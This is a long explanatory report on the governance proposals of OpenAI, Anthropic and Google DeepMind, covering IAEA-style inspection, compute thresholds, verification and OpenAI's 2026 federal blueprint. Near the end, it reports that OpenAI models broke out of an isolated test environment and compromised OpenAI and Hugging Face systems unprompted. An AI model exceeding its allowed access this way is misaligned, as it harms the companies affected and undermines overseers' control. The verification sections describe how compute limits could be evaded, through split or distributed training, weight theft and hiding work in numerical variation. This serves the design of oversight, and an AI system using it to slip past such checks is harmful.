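# What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Want Governments and International Bodies to Do About Advanced AI

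## What roles can governments and international bodies play in the end stage of AI development?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the West's three leading frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis runs it. All three have told governments what to do about advanced AI, but their advice is hard to understand without knowing how they expect AI to develop.

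### What the labs expect

In May 2023, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They also looked beyond that to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Forecasts from 2026 give shorter timelines. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of the current trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, was probably a few years away.

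By late September 2026, President Trump had told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. A federal document about "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot, while the labs use the term for something much stronger.

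The other forecast is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), gives evidence from inside the company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. The May 2025 model made the code roughly three times as fast, and the April 2026 model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People still chose which problems to work on. If AI took over that part too, Favaro and Clark expect that the pace of progress would depend on computing power rather than human effort.

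The end stage is the period in which AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work and does much of the work of building its successors. Whether it has begun depends partly on the definition of recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI has used two. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, described it as AI development that AI itself accelerates, and reported early signs of it. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs used a stricter definition. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reported that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, but said this was not recursive self-improvement. A law that took effect at "recursive self-improvement" would therefore already apply under the June definition but not the September one.

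If the forecasts are roughly right, a lab that decides alone to slow down mostly changes who is in front, as Favaro and Clark point out, so even a cautious company has a reason to keep going. No one outside the labs is currently in charge of that decision, and Lehane concedes that the labs largely set their own rules for frontier risks. Governments are the obvious candidates to step in because they can bind all the competitors in a country at once and negotiate with other governments, but they are slow. Amodei worries that AI could go from a toy to the full "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He also doubts that anyone can safely entrust such systems entirely to governments or entirely to companies.

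### The institutions the labs borrow from

The labs rarely propose a public body from scratch. They usually point to one that exists.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money from its member states to build and run machines that few of them could afford alone, and it has no policing role. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs before the aircraft may carry passengers, and can ground a model it has already certified.

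The fourth, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much younger. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which dates CAISI to June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute under that name. Its official page now uses the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the labs' proposals mostly use CAISI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests AI models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mission also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests frontier models, and the two have jointly tested models before release.

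### Eight public roles

Gathering information is the least intrusive thing a government can do. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found the same core requirements in laws and bills from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Amodei supported starting with information gathering because, he argued, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst of them.

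Testing goes further because it gives a public body its own evidence, so it need not rely on the company's account. In May 2026, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public may learn little about how such testing works. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

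A bad test result matters more if the state can license or block the model. A licence requires the company to get permission before it acts, while a blocking power lets it act until the state tells it to stop. In the clearest recent case of blocking, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models on national security grounds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called those grounds undefined.

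Controls on release don't cover models that a lab uses internally to build the next one, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. Pacing is meant to address this by deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. The simplest example is OpenAI's 2023 proposal that the leading developers agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Altman and his colleagues did not say what unit would be used to measure that growth, and the right choice is not obvious. Amodei has since asked for legal speed limits aimed at preventing full recursive self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

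If one country limits the pace of AI development, developers elsewhere can catch up, so states may need to make agreements with each other and verify them. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. They think AI is a harder case because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and electricity have many innocent uses, and a country that cheats while the others pause could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Agreements can be much more modest. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would need no inspectors.

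Even if the labs ignore them, states can defend against attacks. In 2026, for example, California's legislature passed AB 1864, a bill that would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. This would make it harder for someone who has already got dangerous advice from a chatbot to act on it. In cybersecurity, the bottleneck is now patching flaws. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic effort to find flaws in important software, a single model found more than ten thousand serious ones.

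If AI does most of the valuable work, the income may go to whoever owns the AI, and governments already have the means to redistribute it. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which would pay people who move to a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would consider a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

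Finally, governments could build or own the systems themselves. OpenAI raised this in 2023 as an alternative to the yearly limit, suggesting that major governments could set up a joint project that would absorb many existing efforts. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI". At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis spoke of a long-held dream that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Building or owning the systems is the most drastic role on the list, since the labs would stop being independent competitors. It also concentrates power in the state, an outcome Amodei fears.

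One organization is unlikely to do all of this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the international work into four functions: scientific understanding, common standards, access to the benefits, and collective security. It predicts that a patchwork of overlapping bodies will perform them, because some tasks need every country to take part, others only work among a few like-minded countries, and treaties take too long. The drawbacks are that there would be gaps between the bodies and governments could choose whichever forum suits them.

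### Constraining and ratifying

By July 2026 the heads of the three labs broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that sets standards and can limit access to dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This agreement leaves open how much power governments would have over the labs, since a government could have very little or a great deal in any of the eight roles.

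To constrain a lab, a public body must be able to stop or change something the lab would otherwise do. The Commerce Department's order constrained Anthropic by requiring it to stop serving foreign customers. To ratify is to endorse, record or write into law what a lab has already chosen to do. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is closer to ratification. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments signed by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One practice the accord encourages resembles the use of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like that of employees, which Anthropic had already volunteered to do.

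Rules that ratify what labs already do can still be useful. A promise is harder to drop when money gets tight if it is written into law, and a rule based on the most careful lab's habits may force a careless lab to change. Rules that constrain labs can be clumsy or corrupt. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models, but only over four named risks and with protection against political favouritism. It is hard to tell whether a rule ratifies or constrains, because outsiders seldom know what a lab would have done without it. The text of a proposal is easier to examine, and four questions about it are mostly enough to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

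1. Who sets the standard? A law may tell a lab to write a safety framework and then keep to it. The state can punish a breach, but the lab chose the content. Regulators nearly always consult the companies, because the companies have the expertise, so what counts is who decides when they disagree.

2. Can the public body say no? A body that can only publish findings or recommend fixes leaves the decision with the lab. Where there is a veto, it matters whether it covers training and internal use or only public release.

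3. What happens if the public body is late or underfunded? When US antitrust agencies let the waiting period on a merger run out, the companies may go ahead. When the Food and Drug Administration misses its target date for a new drug, the drug stays off the market. The same shortage of staff therefore favours the company in one system and holds it back in the other. In a critique of OpenAI's June 2026 plan, Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the analyst objected that what reads as a list of obligations is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

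4. Would the rule bind the lab that proposes it? A steelmaker that asks for a tariff on foreign steel is asking for regulation, though not of itself. With AI the thing to look for is the threshold, often a compute threshold, meaning an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. The lab's own models may fall below it. Or they may fall above it while the lab already does everything the rule demands, in which case the cost lands on its competitors.

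## What did OpenAI propose in 2023, and could a body like the IAEA work for AI?

### The post of 22 May 2023

In OpenAI's post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever mainly asked for an international authority to oversee any AI effort above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, limit how widely companies deploy them, and set security requirements.

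They called this "something like an IAEA", which understates the proposal. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, but its safety standards for reactors are mostly advisory, and national regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors and shut them down. An agency that could restrict deployment would be more like a global FAA that also had the IAEA's inspectors.

Even so, the list leaves out the power to stop a training run. That power would have to come from the joint government project or from the yearly limit on capability growth, which the new agency would back, and OpenAI didn't choose between the two. A joint project would merge the competitors and let whoever runs it decide how fast to go, while a yearly limit would leave them competing, so somebody would have to catch any that went over.

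Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require. Individual countries could then implement the same requirements, and the international agency would come "eventually". This order is practical because companies could have started immediately, but nothing would constrain them until a country demanded more than they were already doing.

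Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Altman and his co-founders placed the systems of 2023 below it, comparing their risks to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have regulated anything OpenAI was then selling. An exemption makes sense because a university lab or a small start-up could not comply with rules strict enough for superintelligence. But OpenAI gave no number for the threshold, so an outsider can't tell when a model has crossed it.

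They also explained why they weren't proposing to stop development altogether. They said that the benefits are enormous, and that because building superintelligence gets cheaper every year and more groups keep joining in, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. This argument fits awkwardly with the rest of the plan, because limiting how fast developers advance takes much the same monitoring as a ban. Either way, somebody has to notice when a developer breaks the limit. If tracking computing power and energy could make the agency workable, as OpenAI hoped, it could support a ban too, at least while superintelligence needs a huge data centre. The best defence of the distinction is that a developer allowed to grow a little each year has less to gain from cheating than one not allowed to grow at all. A ban would also have to hold when the necessary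 hardware costs no more than a car, though by then a threshold based on computing power would be hard to enforce too.

### Altman's request for licences

Six days before the post, Altman had made a more concrete proposal to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what reforms they would make if they were in charge for a day. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as one for whether they can copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results.

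Congress could have created a national licence on its own, without a treaty. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised China, Altman replied that the controls must have global effect but that a world organization wasn't strictly necessary. As in the post, he exempted existing models, telling Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for models closer to AGI.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should go. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, though regulators would have to move the line as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define it by what a model can do, and suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. The manipulation test would be hard to apply because nearly any chatbot can persuade some people.

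The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing regulators to handle particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and industry critic, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products afterwards, according to Tech Policy Press.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Altman returned to the IAEA comparison in 2026. To judge it, one has to know what the agency's inspectors actually do.

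The process starts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which prohibits states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those states to accept safeguards, as VCDNP (2022), a Vienna think tank, explains. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, though they let the IAEA inspect some civil sites.

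Each state under safeguards then declares the type, quantity, location and use of its nuclear material, according to the IAEA. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors count fuel rods and containers of powder, measure what is in them, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records.

The formal aim of IAEA safeguards, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency therefore has specific materials to look for and a threshold for each.

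Seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved the material between visits. According to the IAEA, inspectors also take environmental samples, which can reveal work that a state never declared, and make some visits unannounced. In 2014 the agency carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, applied more than 23,000 seals and received almost a million accounting entries (IAEA, 2015). Its regular safeguards budget that year was 131 million euros, which is small by a frontier lab's standards.

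At the end of each yearly cycle, the agency judges whether the state has kept its commitments, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement and calls on it to remedy the breach. It must also report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off its assistance and suspend a state's membership privileges.

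### What happened with Iran

Iran is a good test because inspectors had measured its material before they lost access to it. The agency put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits the director general's warning that it could be enough for up to ten bombs.

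In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has kept inspectors out of them since. The agency doesn't know exactly where Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant is, according to a joint statement by four Western powers in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

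On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such report on Iran in 20 years. After the 2006 report, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. This time Russia and China, which can veto any Council action, voted against the report, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged a response unlikely. In November, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for.

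Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador has called safe access to the bombed sites materially impossible, while the four Western powers cite the agency's view that no technical obstacle remains. Whoever is right, the agency can't settle the matter by force. It can measure, and it can tell other governments when it is no longer able to.

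A state can also leave the NPT. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as it takes to train a large AI model.

### A treaty and a declaration for AI

The first step does not transfer well to AI. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and exempts the recognised nuclear powers. Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so an AI agency built on the same terms would exempt the two countries it most needs to inspect. It would need terms closer to those of the missile treaty that Favaro and Clark cite, under which the two strongest parties inspected each other.

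Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a bargain in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody can make it safe. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of a governing council. Each country could verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust a neutral agency's word.

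Declarations look easier. States could declare their AI chips, the data centres that hold them and the training runs they plan. Advanced chips are expensive and specialised, and few companies make up their supply chain, so Scher and colleagues think governments could track new ones from the factory. Finding chips already sold would take more effort, combining sales records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

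### Counting computation

The AI counterpart of weighing uranium is counting operations, the individual sums that chips perform during training. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the level above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip since 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and training might use 40% of that, which gives an effective 4 × 10¹⁴. The sum is then short:

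- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip, or about 8,000 years.
- 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 29,000 chips working for 100 days.

An inspector could find a site of that size. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of around $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips alone would cost about $900 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes use. Even an inspector who came once a month would arrive while the run was still going. OpenAI's hope of tracking computing power and energy was reasonable for projects this large.

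The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets much lower thresholds. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the cap seems enough to prevent prohibited runs. But they would reach 10²² in 18 days, so small unmonitored clusters could carry out runs that are supposed to need approval.

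### What the count misses

Better algorithms are the most serious problem. As methods improve, a given capability takes less computation, so a fixed limit on operations permits increasingly strong models. If the same result took a third as much computation each year, the run that needed 29,000 chips would need about 1,100 after three years and about 40 after six. Faster chips would lower the number further. Regulators could keep cutting the threshold, but each cut brings more ordinary businesses and universities under regulation.

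Scher and colleagues would deal with this by restricting research into better algorithms. That might work, but inspectors would then have to look for training methods, which can fit on a page of notes and are harder to find than a warehouse full of chips. OpenAI's warning about surveillance is strongest against this kind of inspection, though it is weak against chip counting alone.

The count can also miss computation after training. A model may solve harder problems when it computes for longer on each one, which adds nothing to its training total. In the end stage, this later computation could matter most. Thousands of copies of a model doing AI research would count as use of an existing model, so a data centre could pass an inspection for forbidden training while its AI systems designed their successors. The monitoring in the draft begins by distinguishing use from training, which is necessary,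 but inspectors would also need to know what the copies were working on.

A developer could also spread training out, by dividing the 29,000 chips among ten sites or using a tenth as many for 1,000 days. The 16-chip cap makes this harder for the largest runs, which would need about 1,800 hidden clusters. But 18 clusters of 16 chips could together reach the draft's 10²⁴ limit in 100 days if the connections between them didn't slow the work. At present they would slow it considerably, but methods for training over ordinary internet links would make the cap much weaker.

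Finally, somebody could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Accounting reveals a theft of uranium because the material is missing from the store, but copying weights leaves the originals and every declared chip in place. The thief also needs far fewer chips to run the model than the owner needed to train it. Chip accounting can't help with this, so the power over security that OpenAI wanted for its agency matters as much as the power to inspect.

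### Looking inside the data centre

Inspectors would therefore have to establish what the chips are doing as well as where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions didn't yet exist, but that more access could often replace them. If a chip can't reliably report what it is running, for example, an inspector can check in person at the data centre. The draft agreement of 2025 takes the same approach, with continuous physical access at first and tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips later.

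An inspector with enough access to recognise a training run may also see things that a company or an army wants to keep secret. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own plan. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, but they can usually do their job by weighing and sampling nuclear material, without learning how to build a better reactor.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, in the hope that each covers the weak points of the others. The layers have to deal with problems such as finding hidden back doors in large numbers of chips, counting computation correctly when a system repeats some operations, and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments.

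The paper also discusses variation in a model's answers, an engineering problem with no counterpart in inspecting a uranium store. An inspector could check a company's records by rerunning a sample of the recorded work and comparing the answers. But the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. An inspector who accepts small differences may let a cheating company hide something in them, but one who accepts none will fail honest companies.

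Confirming that nobody has built an undeclared data centre with 29,000 chips needs little new technology, but confirming that nobody is using an approved data centre for forbidden research needs a lot. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that new ways of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist.

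### Who would act on a violation

If inspectors found a forbidden training run, a process like the IAEA's would send the case to the Board and then to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Iran needed allies on the Council to avoid new sanctions, but the United States or China could veto sanctions against itself. The last step of the IAEA process would probably have no effect on the countries that matter most in AI.

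The remaining deterrent would be the threat that the other side stops complying too. Arms control between rivals has often depended on that threat, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the history of arms control as evidence that even rival powers can cooperate against extreme shared risks. The threat works better when cheating gives a slow advantage. If a few months of forbidden training could produce a decisive lead, retaliation might come too late, so an AI agreement needs faster detection than a nuclear one, but it has fewer tools for it.

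There is also little time to build the agency. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the NPT, which gave it most of its present work, came into force 13 years later, in 1970. The labs expect the end stage within a few years. OpenAI's order of steps partly addresses this, because companies and individual countries can develop inspection practices and tools before any treaty exists. An agency that inherited working inspectors and tested equipment could start much faster than the IAEA did, but it would still need the United States and China to let those inspectors in.

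### One agency or several

The Carnegie Endowment doubts that a single agency is the right form. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed OpenAI's idea soon after the post, but by early 2024, in Carnegie's account, the search for a single institution had faded. The patchwork of bodies that Carnegie describes instead would resemble climate policy, where treaties, scientific panels, funds and networks of cities work side by side and none has authority over the rest. Most of the patchwork would begin as non-binding agreements, because Carnegie considers treaties on many AI questions impossible to negotiate in the short and medium term.

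This forecast has held up well, but it is a weaker objection to OpenAI's proposal than it seems. Altman and his co-founders wanted their agency to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. The nuclear system is itself a patchwork, with a treaty, an inspectorate, the Security Council and a group of exporting states that agree on what not to sell. An AI inspectorate could likewise be one body among many.

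The patchwork helps least with limits on training, which are what the inspectorate would have to check. If several bodies set different standards for AI in hospitals, the gaps can be fixed later. But a limit on training fails if one country with enough chips stays outside it, and non-binding agreements give that country no reason to join. The Carnegie Endowment itself cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left the rules there extremely fragmented. Those powers include the United States and China, whose data centres an AI inspectorate would most need to enter.

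## What has OpenAI asked of governments since 2023?

OpenAI has stopped asking for the licences that Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023. It has repeatedly raised the idea of an international agency. In June 2026 it also proposed a detailed plan for US law that would make government testing mandatory but still let developers decide what to release.

### 2025: relief from state laws

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked for preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Under the proposal, AI companies would get relief from state rules and work with the federal government voluntarily. In May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

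In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for models closer to AGI than those then on sale. The models of 2025 were two years closer, so by his earlier reasoning the case for licences should have grown. He could defend the change by noting that his proposal never covered the models of 2023 and that Chinese competition had since become much stronger.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI argued that existing legal tools should cope if AI progresses gradually. But the company said that if superintelligence arrives quickly, normal regulation probably can't keep up, and the labs would need to work closely with executive agencies in several countries. The argument has some merit, since an agency can react in weeks and Congress usually can't. However, an agency can only use powers that a legislature has given it, so legislators still have to pass the law in advance.

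### 2026: back to an international body

In February 2026 Altman told a summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like an IAEA" for AI, nearly repeating the wording of the 2023 post. In April OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper on sharing the gains from AI. OpenAI noted in June that the paper also covered playbooks for containing dangerous models and new approaches to international coordination.

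On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the international body should help to coordinate the leading AI efforts and let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The post includes slowing development, which was not among the powers proposed for the agency in 2023, but it does not propose the inspection powers needed to enforce a slowdown.

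In the same post, Altman and Pachocki said OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, and they expected that AI might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder found these goals somewhat at odds with the call for a possible slowdown. Altman and Pachocki's answer is that researchers need AI's help with alignment, the hard problem of getting AI to do what people intend. They also wrote that commercial and national competition is hard to escape, which is a reason to want an outside body even while competing.

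On 1 July, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the Financial Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs".

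The proposal's closest thing to an enforcement tool is access to the technology. Under a similar bargain in the nuclear treaty, states that give up the bomb can get help with civilian nuclear power. Withholding access could work well against a country that has no frontier lab and wants to buy from one, but it can't work against labs such as OpenAI, because they already have their own models. SiliconANGLE also calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

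### What the June blueprint would require

OpenAI published its plan for federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week as a White House executive order on voluntary testing. It wants Congress to start from the common elements of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Labs would test their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, secure their unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers. CAISI would become a permanent agency with its own funding, competitive pay for technical staff and access to classified computers.

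The largest addition to the state laws is a mandatory evaluation. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could then recommend changes, but OpenAI specifies that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

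The proposal would require labs to have their models tested, but it would not require the models to pass. This is weaker than Altman's 2023 request, which would have required models to pass their tests, and stronger than the executive order, which left testing voluntary.

### Testing without a veto

*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, makes a case for leaving out the veto. Mowshowitz thinks it is hard to object to an evaluation that has a time limit and doesn't block anything by itself. He expects that if the results are alarming enough, national security officials will act whether or not the law tells them to, and the major labs will take the hint. He also prefers CAISI, a civilian agency, to the National Security Agency. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that classified testing could become a licensing system in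 practice.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic that same month supports the prediction about officials, because Congress had passed no law on licensing frontier models. So leaving the veto out of the blueprint wouldn't stop the government from blocking models. Officials would do it with whatever older powers they could find, and without criteria written for AI.

Publishing CAISI's advice also puts some pressure on labs to follow it. If a lab releases a model against that advice and someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyer can use the advice as strong evidence in court. In its plan, OpenAI opposes any blanket protection from liability for severe harms, which would keep that legal risk in place.

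Fatima Faisal Khan, who annotated the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks disclosure and liability are workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. Khan also objects that the deadline removes the remaining pressure just when CAISI is overloaded. A draft House bill from the same period implied about $100 million a year for the agency. Testing costs little compared with training a model, so Khan expects the main shortage to be experts, whom the labs can pay more. Congress could match CAISI's funding to its workload, or give it a limited extension when it runs late.

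Congress would also have to decide when the time limit starts. The blueprint has no provision for pausing it when a developer is slow to hand over a model or answer questions, so a developer could gain by delaying.

A rule on government purchasing partly offsets the deadline. Federal agencies couldn't use frontier systems without a recognised safety evaluation, so a lab that released a model after CAISI missed the deadline might have no government customers for it until someone finished the tests. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable provisions because the government fully controls what it buys. The penalty would be modest for a company that sells mainly to consumers and businesses.

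### Audits and incident reports

Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the safety rules, including its own published framework. One weakness is that the lab chooses and pays the auditor. Khan points out that the lab also writes the framework and the report and decides what to black out as a trade secret or security risk, and that the audit doesn't test whether the report is complete or the redactions are fair. Khan proposes that the lab file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator.

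There are also hardly any qualified auditors yet, so CAISI would have to certify them and help fund them. Khan questions whether that is worth the effort. The US government uses private assessors to vet cloud software because there is too much of it for officials to check. There are only about five frontier labs, so government staff could audit them directly, probably sooner and more independently.

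In June, OpenAI proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that its models later broke out of their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, according to the paper. The June wording probably wouldn't have covered this incident, because the models were still being tested and had not been deployed.

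By September OpenAI had changed its position. Lehane wrote that companies should promptly notify an organization if, during development or evaluation, their models get around its security and then access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. Congress would still need to define a reportable incident, which can take years. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of one four years later.

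### Monitoring recursive self-improvement

The blueprint makes separate proposals for models that a lab uses only internally, which a test before public release would miss. Developers would give CAISI measurements of their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and certified outside assessors would periodically evaluate those measurements, along with internal deployments and security. CAISI would then advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace.

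There is no agreed way to measure any of this. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods as an urgent priority, together with the labs, academic researchers, security agencies and foreign partners. Khan considers the choice of benchmark the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. The labs would help write it and supply its data. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over the text.

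The blueprint also says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should be made through democratic processes. But the pace depends partly on thousands of decisions about what to train, use and release, which the blueprint leaves to the developers. If CAISI found that a lab was close to full recursive self-improvement and lacked adequate safeguards, it could tell Congress, which would then have to write a law.

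### The price: state laws

In exchange, OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on matters such as child safety and electricity.

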